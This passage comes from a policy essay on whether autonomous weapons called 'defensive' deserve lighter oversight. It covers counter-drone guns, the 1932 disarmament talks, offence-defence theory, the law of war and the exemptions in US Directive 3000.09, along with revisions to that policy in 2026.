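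If a weapon counts as defensive whenever it protects units that might come under fire later, very few weapons are excluded. The Harpy would count, because it protects aircrews by destroying the enemy radars that guide missiles against them. It would count even when the aircraft are on their way to bomb the enemy and the radar belongs to the side that is defending itself in that battle.

### Two guns against drones

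Bullfrog is a robotic mount that aims an ordinary machine gun at drones. Military Times (2026) reported in July that the US Marine Corps had chosen it for an anti-drone system carried on two light vehicles. The manufacturer, Allen Control Systems, advertises it against "incoming threats", which sounds like interception. That description fits a drone carrying explosives better than one carrying only a camera, though a camera drone may be used to direct artillery fire at the vehicles carrying Bullfrog.

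Reports disagree about the operator's role in firing the Bullfrog. *Gun turret startup Allen Control Systems raises $30 million Series A round* (Mathews, March 2025) describes a person pressing a button to fire, and reports the company's position that it automates only the aiming. TechSpot also reports that the operator approves each shot. But *Allen Control Systems to supply Bullfrog weapon systems to South Korea, UAE* (Sengupta) calls the system fully autonomous with a human "on the loop". Army Recognition lists both a semi-autonomous and a fully autonomous mode, so both descriptions could be correct if each armed force chooses which mode to use. The company's announcement of the Marine Corps deal does not mention who authorises fire.

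Much of Bullfrog's appeal is its price. The company claims a cost of as little as $10 for each drone destroyed, while Military Times puts some interceptor missiles at around $4 million. The difference is a good reason to use a gun instead of a missile, but no reason to replace the operator's consent with a veto, since the bullets cost the same under both.

Lack of time might be a reason to let the gun fire at a drone unless the operator vetoes it, rather than wait for approval. The gun has an effective range of about 800 metres, which a drone flying at 180 km/h crosses in 16 seconds. But if sensors detect the drone farther away, the operator can examine it and approve the engagement before it comes into range.

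Bullfrog also shows that a weapon labelled "counter-drone" can be used against other targets. According to TechSpot, company footage shows the gun switching from targets in the air to targets on the ground. TechSpot saw no sign of software that would stop the gun from identifying people as targets, although a video would be unlikely to show whether such software exists. The machine gun itself is effective against people, so if Bullfrog fires only at drones, that is because of its software settings and the crew's orders.

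Ukraine's Sky Sentinel is a turret that aims a heavy machine gun at Russian attack drones. When it guards a city, it is defensive in all three senses. C-UAS Hub, a trade website, reports that the turret has had success in battle, but it is unclear whether an operator has to approve each burst. A pilot typically steers Ukrainian interceptor drones towards the target, and software sometimes takes over for the final approach. Because the pilot chooses the target, those drones depend on consent.

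Even in Ukraine's case, whether a weapon's use counts as defensive depends on whether one considers the whole war or a single operation. In August 2024 Ukraine sent troops into Russia's Kursk region. A turret that protected those troops from drones would have been part of a defensive war, but it would also have helped an offensive continue.

### The 1932 attempt to list offensive weapons

Governments have tried before to sort weapons into offensive and defensive types. In February 1932, delegates from about 60 countries met in Geneva for a disarmament conference. They struggled to agree on how many weapons each country could have, so in April they endorsed "qualitative disarmament", which meant banning or restricting the types that most helped an attacker. The idea was attractive because if every country gave up the weapons it needed to break through its neighbours' defences, all of them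 would be safer, whatever their intentions.

The conference asked expert commissions on land, naval and air weapons to identify the types that were most specifically offensive, most effective against national defence or most threatening to civilians. A weapon can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. A heavy gun that can destroy a border fortress may pose little danger to a distant city, while a bomber can threaten the city without helping an army take territory.

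The experts mostly gave answers that suited their own governments. The Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga joked that whether a weapon is offensive depends on which end of it you are looking at. Britain and the United States, which had large battle fleets, regarded battleships as defensive and submarines as offensive. Countries with weaker fleets tended to argue the reverse. Germany, which the Treaty of Versailles had forbidden to own tanks, wanted to count all tanks as offensive, whereas Britain objected only to heavy ones.

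Besides self-interest, the experts faced the difficulty that the same weapon can be used to attack or to defend. An army can use tanks to invade a country or to drive invaders out, and it can use a heavy gun to attack a fortress or to defend one. The experts were also trying to settle a political dispute with technical definitions. France wanted guarantees of its security before it disarmed, and Germany wanted the same rights as other countries.

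In June, the American president Herbert Hoover proposed abolishing all tanks, large mobile guns and bombers, which would have avoided some of the arguments about borderline cases. The conference did not adopt his plan. Germany walked out in October 1933, and the negotiations collapsed the following year.

The conference failed for reasons that went well beyond its definitions, so its failure doesn't prove that the distinction is meaningless. It does show how strongly governments' own arsenals influence how they define a defensive weapon. A navy with the Phalanx has reason to prefer a definition that covers any gun protecting a ship, and an army with sentry guns has reason to prefer one that covers any gun protecting a border.

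### When can others tell offence from defence?

John Simon, Britain's foreign secretary in 1932, argued that some weapons are clearly offensive or clearly defensive, even if nobody can say exactly where the line between the two is. The political scientist Robert Jervis took a similar view in his 1978 article *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*. The security dilemma is that when one country arms itself to feel safer, its neighbours often feel less safe and arm themselves in return.

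Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether countries can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, and on whether attacking is easier than defending. The dilemma is worst when attacking is easier and the weapons look alike, because even peaceful countries then have to buy weapons that frighten their neighbours. If defending is easier and the weapons look different, a peaceful country can protect itself without threatening anyone, and it gets a warning when a neighbour buys offensive weapons.

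| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons look alike | Most dangerous: countries that want only safety arm like aggressors | The dilemma remains, but countries can often be safe at the same time |
| Weapons look different | Peaceful countries can show their intentions, but aggression may still pay | Safest: countries can protect themselves without threatening others |

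For Jervis, a weapon is purely defensive if it can keep an enemy out of a country but cannot enter the enemy's territory. A fortress is the clearest example. Velez-Green applies much the same standard to robots, proposing that defensive ones be stationary and short-range so that other countries can see they are no use for conquest. The SGR-A1 meets this standard better than the Phalanx, which travels on a warship, or the Marines' Bullfrog, which travels on a vehicle.

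This result makes it hard to rely on a single test of whether a weapon is defensive. The fixed border gun threatens a neighbouring country least, but it is also the only one of the five weapons whose intended targets are always people. It may reassure the government across the border and still be a serious danger to a lost civilian or a defector.

Jervis recognised that even a weapon that has to wait for its target can support an attack, and gave air defence as his example. In October 1973 the Egyptian army crossed the Suez Canal to attack Israeli forces, while its missile batteries covered the battlefield. The batteries shot at Israeli aircraft that came within range, and the attack would hardly have been possible without this protection.

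Jack Levy objected in a 1984 article, *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology*, that scholars had given "offensive" and "defensive" too many meanings. Some meant how easily an army could take territory, others the characteristics of weapons, and others how much a country gained by striking first. The first and last of these can differ, since accurate nuclear missiles may give an advantage to whoever fires first without helping anyone to occupy land. Levy concluded that a theory might be plausible under one definition and false under another, so switching between definitions made theories hard to test.

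Keir Lieber raised a different objection in his 2005 book *War and the Engineers*, which examines railways, late nineteenth-century artillery and small arms, tanks, and nuclear weapons. He found that technology had much less influence on whether wars started, and on who won them, than Jervis's approach suggests. For example, Germany's rapid victory over France in 1940 owed more to how the Germans used their tanks than to the tanks themselves, since France and its allies also had plenty of good ones. Later in the war, tanks also helped the Germans slow the Soviet advance.

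Levy's objection weakens official claims about defensive weapons more than Lieber's does, because officials often shift from interception to protection to defensive war without acknowledging it. They can fix this by specifying which one they mean. Lieber's objection applies mainly to predictions about war and peace. One can still check whether a gun fires only at missiles, but the objection suggests that buying such guns is poor evidence of a government's intentions.

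### How a shield can support an attack

The clearest argument that a shield can be dangerous comes from nuclear strategy, where a shield can protect its owner much better if the owner strikes first. Suppose two countries have 1,000 nuclear missiles each, and one of them builds a shield that can stop 100. If the other country fires all its missiles first, 900 get through and the shield is nearly useless. But if the country with the shield fires first and destroys 90% of the other's missiles, the shield can stop all 100 that are left for retaliation.

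Both countries can work this out in advance. The one without a shield may build more missiles so that enough would survive, or plan to launch earlier in a crisis. Either reaction makes the country with the shield less safe too.

This reasoning lay behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. It banned defences of a whole country and allowed each side two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, one to protect the capital and one to protect a field of nuclear missiles. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site. Protecting missiles that would be used only for retaliation makes an enemy's first strike less attractive, but a country that protects its whole population might think it could strike first and survive. Safeguard, the system from which Patriot's automatic logic reportedly came, guarded a missile field in North Dakota under these rules.

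Not everyone accepted the argument against defences. The Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin had said in 1967 that defences save lives and do not cause arms races. When the United States left the treaty in 2002, it said that it needed protection against small attacks from countries other than Russia. The argument against defences also depends on the numbers in the example. If the first strike destroyed only half of the missiles, 500 would be left, and a shield that stopped 100 of them would make little difference.

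A similar logic applies on a smaller scale to the Phalanx, though it doesn't threaten any country's nuclear deterrent. Schmitt and Thurnher describe ship guns of this kind as fixed and designed "solely for defense". But the gun is fixed to a ship, which can sail to another country's coast. A ship that can survive attacks can stay within range longer and launch more strikes. In early 2024, American destroyers in the Red Sea shot down Houthi missiles and also launched cruise missiles at targets in Yemen. The Gettysburg was likewise protecting a carrier whose aircraft struck targets in Yemen on the same night that the Gettysburg shot one of those aircraft down.

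This does not make intercepting a Houthi missile aggressive. The same ships were protecting merchant vessels, and the United States justified its strikes on Yemen as self-defence. But if both the interception and the strikes count as defensive, the word no longer distinguishes the gun from the cruise missile and only expresses a view of who was in the right.

Allen Control Systems openly links protection to movement, promising that Bullfrog will contribute to "restoring maneuver for Marines on contested battlefields". For a marine whose vehicle cannot move because of drones, this is protection in the ordinary sense, but it may also allow the unit to advance.

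### The law of war makes no exception for defence

The law of war avoids the problem by applying the same rules to both sides. Article 49(1) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". A crew that returns fire is therefore carrying out an attack in the legal sense, even if it is protecting its own base in a war it did not start.

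Three main duties follow. Distinction requires the crew to direct attacks only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack that can be expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions include doing everything feasible to check the target and choosing means that limit civilian harm. They also include cancelling or suspending an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, which is the closest the law comes to a veto.

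The United States has not joined the protocol, but Schmitt and Thurnher note that most of its rules on conducting attacks reflect customary law, which binds countries whether or not they have signed. The detailed rules focus on civilians on land, but Article 57(4) requires all reasonable precautions to avoid civilian deaths in fighting at sea or in the air. A captain must therefore consider whether an aircraft over open water is an airliner before firing at it.

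The same rules apply to defensive and offensive uses, but a defensive purpose can affect the facts to which they are applied. Stopping a missile that would sink a warship is a large military advantage, so it can justify a greater risk of civilian harm than destroying an empty truck would. Destroying an equally important target during an offensive is just as large an advantage. The urgency of an attack also affects which precautions are feasible, since a crew has little time to check a missile that will arrive in a minute. Urgency does not by itself justify skipping checks that the crew has time to make, or designing the weapon so that the crew has no chance to make them.

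The protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when there is doubt. Software that presumes everyone in an area is an enemy reverses that rule, unless the area is so well controlled that no reasonable doubt arises. That condition applies to the SGR-A1 even though the gun protects a border.

### The best case for the distinction

The word "defensive" describes a weapon poorly, but there is a good argument for treating some uses differently. Intercepting munitions over a small, known area should endanger fewer civilians than searching for targets over a large one.

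The type of target explains much of this. A missile has nobody on board, so correctly hitting one does not itself kill anyone, whereas a correct attack on a radar or vehicle may kill its crew and people nearby. Few harmless objects resemble a fast missile flying low over the sea, but many civilian vehicles resemble military ones.

A defender also knows the area in advance, which makes it easier to keep civilians out and to limit where the weapon may fire. According to Martin, crews of the land version of the Phalanx can program sectors in which it will not fire. The system predicts where incoming rockets and shells will land and engages those that would hit the defended area. Its rounds destroy themselves if they miss, because the ammunition normally used on ships could kill people when it came down. Martin claims on one slide that these rounds eliminate collateral damage, but in the conclusion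 only that they reduce it. Theשsecond claim is more plausible, since pieces of the target still fall to the ground.

Limiting weapons to a bounded area also has diplomatic support. An April 2026 summary by the chair of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, calls on countries to limit such weapons to "a defined perimeter" and to ensure that someone can deactivate them in time. A gun beside a runway can meet the perimeter condition much more easily than a drone that searches for hours.

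The number of civilians a weapon could encounter depends on how long it operates as well as on the area it covers. A gun with a range of 2 km covers a circle of about 12.6 square kilometres. A weapon that searches a square 50 km on each side covers 2,500, so at any given moment it could encounter about 200 times as many civilians if they were spread evenly. But if the gun stays in automatic mode for 30 days and the other weapon searches for 2.7 hours, the Harpy's minimum flight time, the gun covers about 9,000 square-kilometre-hours and the searching weapon 6,750. A gun that protects a base permanently can therefore encounter many civilians despite its small area, so its crew also needs to limit how long it stays in automatic mode and what it may fire at.

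Some interceptors also cover a large area. An SM-2 with a range of 200 km could reach targets over about 126,000 square kilometres, fifty times the search area in the example. Aegis can identify many of those targets better than a simple search drone could, and its crew can restrict automatic fire to a much smaller zone. But the best case for supervised defence applies only to unoccupied targets in that smaller zone.

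## How United States policy exempts defensive systems from review

The law of war applies the same rules to attack and defence, but the Pentagon's approval process for weapons treats them differently. Directive 3000.09 requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before fielding (putting them into operational use). Some operator-supervised defensive weapons are exempt from both reviews. Classifying a weapon as defensive can therefore affect who has to examine it before troops get it.

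### What the directive requires of every weapon

Whether or not a weapon is exempt from review, its design must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". Many people take this to mean that a human must be in the loop and approve each attack. In 2013 Human Rights Watch described the policy's first edition as in effect a moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons, although that edition already let senior officials approve them.

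The Department of Defense's 2023 text requires weapons to be designed so that people can exercise judgment over the use of force. It doesn't require someone to approve each shot, and it never uses the phrase "in the loop". Either a commander or an operator can exercise this judgment, and they can do so in advance. For example, a captain who checks that no airliners are due and then switches on a ship's gun for an hour has exercised judgment without seeing a target. If the rule required consent to every shot, the exemption would make no sense, because the exempt weapons fire without it.

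The meaning of "appropriate" is much less clear. Just Security notes that the phrase has no formal or agreed definition, and that in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations said the vagueness was deliberate because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. This is partly reasonable, since a crew has far less time to judge a fast missile than a slow drone. But a standard that adapts to every situation is hard to violate, as Hawley found with the similar requirement for Patriot.

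The directive's other general requirements are more concrete. The armed services must test hardware and software in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt, and must look for unanticipated behaviour. They must certify that operators have been trained to use the weapon with appropriate judgment and care. Lawyers must check that each weapon is consistent with domestic and international law, in particular the law of war. An exempt weapon skips only the senior review and must still meet all of these requirements.

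### What the senior review adds

Three officials must approve a weapon at each of the two reviews, one before development and one before fielding. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second. A working group of officials, lawyers, testers and military staff supports them.

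Before development, the reviewers verify, among other things, that the weapon as designed can keep its engagements within the time and area its commander intends, that the services have planned adequate tests, and that a preliminary legal review is complete. Before fielding, the reviewers check that the services have shown that the controls, training and procedures work, and that programmers can change the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The services must also have arranged to monitor the system for changes that could cause failures.

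Much of this repeats what the directive already requires of exempt weapons. The main difference is that the service that wants an exempt weapon does most of the checking itself, under the ordinary rules for buying equipment, while senior officials from outside the service must sign off on a reviewed weapon.

The reviewers must verify that the weapon's design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets", a requirement that appears nowhere else in the directive. Exempt weapons still need a legal review, and their designers must still reduce unintended engagements to acceptable levels, so nobody may ignore the danger to bystanders. But no senior official has to check that danger specifically. The omission is odd for air defences, whose best-known failures involved an airliner and friendly aircraft.

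Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are. The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons have gone through review, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. The directive establishes a way to authorise offensive fully autonomous weapons, and the public does not know whether anyone has used it. The directive therefore doesn't support Just Security's reading that the United States does not currently authorise such weapons. Just Security also notes that the Pentagon has never directly said so.

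### The exemption in 2012 and 2023

The first version of the exemption, in the Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, covered "human-supervised" weapons that selected and engaged targets other than humans "for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". The weapon had to provide either static defence of a manned installation or onboard defence of a manned platform, such as a ship. The department amended the directive slightly in 2017. The 2023 edition kept most of these terms, but widened the exemption and added a second clause for uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

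| Condition | 2012: people at the site or on board | 2023: people at the site or on board | 2023: uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Required | Required | Required |
| Targets | Anything but humans selected as targets | Materiel | Materiel |
| Area | Local defence | Local defence | No condition |
| Type of attack | Time-critical or saturation | Time-critical or saturation | No condition |
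| Position of the weapon | On board, when defending a platform | May be elsewhere on a network | No condition |

The change from "human-supervised" to "operator-supervised", which worried some critics, makes little difference on its own because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

The limit to materiel targets excludes a sentry gun that targets people, as the 2012 wording did. But the Pentagon counts aircraft, ships and tanks as materiel, even though they may have people inside, so a supervised gun that fires at a piloted aircraft can qualify for the exemption under either edition.

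Networked defence is a bigger change. Under the 2023 text, a launcher on a hill several kilometres from a base can defend it, and one ship can defend another. This makes military sense because weapons in a group can cover each other's blind spots and the best-placed one can fire. But the supervisor may then be too far away to disable the weapon by hand. "Local" also becomes harder to interpret. It presumably refers to the area around the base or ship, not around the weapon, but the directive gives no distance.

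The clause on uncrewed vehicles and vessels is the loosest of the three. It requires supervision, materiel targets and a defensive purpose, but it doesn't repeat the requirements that the defence be local and the attack time-critical. The drafters may have thought that "defending" a boat implied defending it from something nearby. They may also have wanted a broad clause because an uncrewed boat has nobody aboard to repel boarders or fire back.

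Still, the looser conditions apply where there is less to protect. By the earlier comparison of consent and veto, the case for firing by default depends on how much harm a missed attack would do. If only human lives count and the attack would destroy only an empty boat, that harm is zero and the system should never fire by default. It is hard to see why automatic fire to save a machine should face fewer conditions than automatic fire to save a crew, even though money and military value count for something and the boat may be protecting people elsewhere.

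The policy also exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review, as well as autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some forms of jamming. The second exemption doesn't require an operator who can intervene, so an unsupervised drone jammer could qualify.

The 2012 text also required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they would not choose new targets by themselves if they lost contact. The 2023 edition drops that sentence and instead exempts a semi-autonomous weapon only if no mode is intended to work autonomously. A drone intended to pick its own targets when jammed could not have used the exemption in 2012, and it cannot use it now. The old sentence was stricter about accidents, because it required a design that kept the weapon from choosing new targets even if nobody intended it to.

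### One gun, three uses

The 2023 directive includes a flow chart to help officials decide whether a weapon needs senior review. It contains four questions about exemption:

- Is the weapon substantially the same as one that an earlier senior review approved, or intended only for semi-autonomous use?
- Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks materiel, to defend installations or platforms with people against time-critical or saturation attacks?
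- Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks materiel, to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels?
- Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel?

If the answer to all four questions is no, the weapon needs senior review. Otherwise, it goes through the ordinary acquisition process.

A hypothetical machine gun has a radar, a camera and software that recognises drones, boats and trucks. In automatic mode it fires at whatever its settings allow, and an operator can stop it with a tablet.

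The Army first wants to use the gun to guard a base where 200 soldiers live, and to turn on automatic mode only against swarms of attack drones. The gun is new and has an autonomous mode, so the answer to the first question is no. The answer to the second is yes, so the gun is exempt from review.

Small changes to the plan could alter that answer. If the gun guarded an unstaffed radar station, it would need senior review, because the station has no personnel and is neither a vehicle nor a vessel. Automatic fire at single slow drones might also need senior review, because an attack that leaves the operator six minutes to decide is hardly time-critical, and one drone cannot saturate a defence.

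The Navy then mounts the same gun on an uncrewed patrol boat. Because nobody is on board, the answer to the second question is no, but the answer to the third is yes, so the gun is exempt again. An enemy launch with ten sailors, approaching at 20 knots from 5 km away, would take about eight minutes to arrive, which is ample time for an operator to look at it and give or refuse consent. The exemption still covers a gun intended to fire at the launch automatically, because the launch is materiel and the clause contains no condition about time.

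Finally, the Army mounts the gun on a robotic vehicle and sends it along roads behind enemy lines to find and destroy supply trucks. An operator can still stop it, as before. But the gun is searching for targets rather than defending anything, so all four answers are no. The Army must get approval from the three senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive does not ban this use, so the Army can send out the gun if the officials approve it both times.

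The line between the second and third uses depends heavily on how the service describes them. An enemy truck may carry soldiers who would shoot at the robotic vehicle, so the Army could say that the gun was there to protect the robot from vehicles it met along the road, and argue that the third question applied. A reasonable official should reject that argument when the robot's whole mission is to look for trucks. But the clause sets no limit on distance or type of attack, so the official would find little in its text to support the rejection.

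The Army could also avoid review by building a version without the automatic mode, so that an operator selects every target, because that version would be semi-autonomous. Some weapons are harder to classify. Just Security describes a drone swarm that an operator sends to attack a particular formation of tanks, which has scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the swarm then searches the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether it is still attacking the group the operator selected. If the services intend a weapon to search like this, the answer determines whether it needs senior review.

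### Intended use, changed missions and waivers

The exemption depends more on how the armed forces intend to use a weapon than on what it can do. This is sensible up to a point, because almost any gun that can hit a drone can also hit a truck, and a rule based only on capability would send nearly everything to senior review. But a rule based on intention relies on people to state their intentions accurately.

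The first judgment about whether a weapon needs review falls largely to the service that wants it, because that service is responsible for submitting weapons that do. The working group gives advice when a service asks for it. The directive also tells the Pentagon's acquisition chief to make sure that the rules require a written record of each decision to exempt a weapon, ideally before development and again before fielding. That record could be a useful check inside the Pentagon, but the directive does not require anyone to publish it or send it to Congress.

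Intentions can change after a weapon enters service, so the directive requires a new senior review when modifications take a weapon outside what its reviewers approved. These modifications include substantial changes to its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or the enemy countermeasures it is likely to face. A software update that let an approved anti-drone gun recognise trucks would be a clear example.

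An exempt weapon has no earlier senior approval to compare with, so commanders have to check that it stays within its limits. The heads of the combatant commands, which run US military operations, must ensure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon outside the exemption without specific approval. If a local commander moved the base's gun to the front line and set it to fire at vehicles without that approval, he would break this rule even if he changed nothing in the software. The rule is a good one and partly answers the worry that defensive weapons will end up in other roles. However, the directive provides no inspections to catch breaches, and headquarters could easily miss a setting changed on a tablet.

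The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need" if any one of four officials asks. The 2012 edition named three officials and joined them with "and", which suggests that they had to ask together. It also barred the deputy secretary from waiving the legal review, a limit that the 2023 waiver clause doesn't repeat.

The 2023 waiver is a smaller loophole than it looks, because it covers only the approval requirement and the section that describes the senior review. A weapon with a waiver is still subject to testing, legal review and the rule on human judgment, which puts it in much the same position as an exempt weapon. The more serious gap is that the directive sets no expiry date for waivers, so a weapon rushed into service for one emergency could remain in service after the emergency ends.

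### Is the exemption in the right place?

Human Rights Watch considers the directive an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons and wants a treaty. An internal policy binds only the department that wrote it, and that department can waive or rewrite it. Campaigners also want "meaningful human control", a stronger standard than the directive's "appropriate" judgment. They are right that the directive offers no lasting guarantee. But this is a weak argument against the exemption itself, because a treaty's negotiators would also have to decide how to treat defensive systems such as the Phalanx.

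Horowitz defends the emphasis on judgment by pointing out that nobody continuously oversees even ordinary missiles. A responsible commander can still judge beforehand whether a missile is likely to hit its intended target. Horowitz has also argued that armed forces have their own reasons to avoid unpredictable weapons, which endanger their own troops and may fail when needed.

The history of Patriot makes the second argument less reassuring for exempt systems. The Army wanted a weapon that spared friendly aircraft, but before the 2003 war it did not fix the friend-or-foe system or teach crews to question the software. A senior review would have required someone outside the Army to confirm that the training was adequate and the tests realistic. That might not have been enough, because exercises had already exposed the friend-or-foe problem and the Army still had not fixed it. But the case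 suggests that familiar defensive systems can need outside scrutiny as much as new ones.

Supporters of the exemption can reply that defences against missiles and drones are urgent, and that three of the busiest officials in the Pentagon cannot examine every new gun mount. The workload argument is fair, but the urgency argument is weaker because the waiver already covers urgent cases. A narrower exemption could cover only unoccupied targets and apply the same local and time-critical conditions to crewed and uncrewed platforms. Most interceptions of missiles and attack drones would still qualify, while a gun meant to fire automatically at crewed boats would go to the senior officials for review.

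### The rewrite ordered in 2026

The Trump administration has ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09, though not obviously in that direction. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. DefenseScoop dates the memorandum to 5 June, which made the deadline 3 September. News searches on 4 December 2026 found no revised directive. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished a text without publicising it. Until a replacement appears, the 2023 edition is the best public guide to the rules.

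NSPM-11 does not mention the defensive exemption. It calls for an update consistent with its general policy, parts of which are in tension. The policy includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and an official could see senior review as one of those barriers. But it also calls for rigorous testing and for AI systems that are reliable and controllable.

The memorandum's definition of controllability is weaker than the directive's definition of an operator-supervised weapon. Under the memorandum, a system is controllable if people can monitor its operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed", whereas the directive requires that the operator be able to stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. A missile battery would arguably meet the memorandum's definition if its crew could see that it had hit the wrong aircraft and then switch it off. If the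 revised directive adopted this definition, a weapon could count as supervised even if its operators could intervene only after such damage had occurred.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, objected to the pace of the rewrite. In a letter of 12 June, reported by DefenseScoop, he asked whether the Pentagon had properly analysed how rushing it might increase the risk to its own troops. He warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an enemy might trigger such an incident by deceiving a hastily fielded weapon. If that happened in an allied country, the United States could lose the use of bases there. His argument applies to air defences, which often protect American bases abroad and share the sky with allied aircraft.

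Others want the new text to cover more. *Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank that favours faster adoption of military autonomy, argues that the directive should treat targeting software as a weapon system, because that software may soon decide which drone attacks what. Under this definition, the program that assigns incoming targets to a base's guns and missiles could be an autonomous weapon. This would suit networked defence, where the important choice may happen in a shared computer rather than in any one gun. It would also raise the question of whether the exemption applies, since the same program might direct both defensive guns and attack drones.

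The targeting doctrine that the US military revised in April points towards more autonomy beyond air defence. It predicts that AI will start actions while humans monitor, and states that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to the Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. Speed is also the main reason for letting the Phalanx fire without consent, but this doctrine covers how US forces choose what to attack, and the military often picks the time of an attack itself. Bode and Watts feared roughly this spread from air defence to other weapons.

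The doctrine is less radical than that sentence alone suggests. The passage is in a chapter about the future, and it does not exempt any weapon from Directive 3000.09. The document also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and says the military needs "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but doesn't supply them. In response to the story, a Pentagon official said that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". A Phalanx in automatic mode does both under the directive's definitions, so the statement can be true only if the official did not count the gun's software as AI.

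### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

Exempt weapons go through the ordinary approval process, so a change to that process may matter more for defensive weapons than any rewrite of the senior review. On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the approval of counter-drone systems. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that officials must now treat delays in handling approval requests for these systems as operational risks. The memorandum covers radio frequencies and software approvals as well as weapons.

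ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* gives the main rules for reviews:

- Lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of getting the information they need.
- A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use, unless a material change creates a new risk.
- If tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, officials will give interim or conditional approval while the remaining paperwork continues.
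- An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work.

The memorandum responds to a real problem. Drones have repeatedly flown over American bases, and a defensive system cannot protect a base while it waits for a radio licence. Several of the rules are also sensible, such as not repeating a test that another service has done properly. The Pentagon said the memorandum left the rules on operational use unchanged, and neither account of it mentions any change to Directive 3000.09.

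The memorandum makes refusal harder than approval. An official who says no must justify the decision in writing to an organisation whose job is to field counter-drone systems. This will probably discourage careless refusals, but may also discourage justified ones. Officials must also use existing test results and safety measures from other parts of government to speed up approval for commanders who face the same threat. But a wrong shot is more dangerous at a base beside a busy airport than at a desert outpost, even if the same type of drone threatens both. Whether the rules account for that difference depends on how officials interpret the "same use" and a "material change".

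The exemption removes the senior review for a supervised anti-drone gun on the grounds that the gun will still go through the ordinary process, and the memorandum shortens that process. Each step may be reasonable by itself, but together they leave a ten-day legal review and a safety review, possibly one that another service conducted, as the main checks outside the testing programme.

Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. According to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, it sends completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser, instead of a deputy general counsel named in the first version. It also removes a line about coordinating a "fielding review" with that deputy. The corrections may be purely administrative, and the Pentagon did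 not immediately explain them, but they route the legal reviews through a lawyer who works for the task force in charge of getting these weapons to troops.

### Congress and the planned Autonomous Warfare Command

Congress could make some of these safeguards harder to remove by passing a law that requires supervision and a way to stop engagements, most obviously in the annual defence policy act. The Pentagon could not then drop these requirements by revising its own directive. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes the House and Senate bills as in many ways attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy, with the Senate at times more rigid. The Senate committee's draft reportedly includes requirements for supervision and termination, but it is unclear which weapons they would cover and whether they would allow exemptions or waivers.

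The two chambers had not agreed on a final text by mid-November. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the act's future uncertain, because Democrats are about to take control of both chambers and the parties disagree about defence spending and Iran. Senator Tim Kaine expects Congress to settle the act and the defence spending bill at the same time, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. A news search on 4 December 2026 found no final act, so the draft requirements are not yet law and may never become law.

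The Pentagon is reorganising the people who buy and use these weapons. In July, Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that Hegseth had ordered a single portfolio manager for "unmanned offensive and defensive systems". On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* describes it as dedicated to providing autonomous and robotic systems across the US military.

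The Autonomous Warfare Command is not yet fully set up. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to name a commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but the planners say that Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act in time. In their mission statement, they describe rapidly building affordable uncrewed systems and delivering "persistent combat power", without distinguishing between attack and defence.

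Putting both kinds of system under one organisation could improve oversight if the same experts follow a weapon from one role to the next. It could also make a change of role easier to overlook, since a gun could move from guarding a boat to hunting trucks without leaving the command. Under the 2023 directive, the military departments, the defence agencies and Special Operations Command must submit weapons for senior review. Special Operations Command already buys some of its own equipment. If the new command gets similar powers to buy weapons, the revised directive will have to name it too, or it may be unclear who must submit its weapons.

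## How treaty proposals treat supervised defensive weapons

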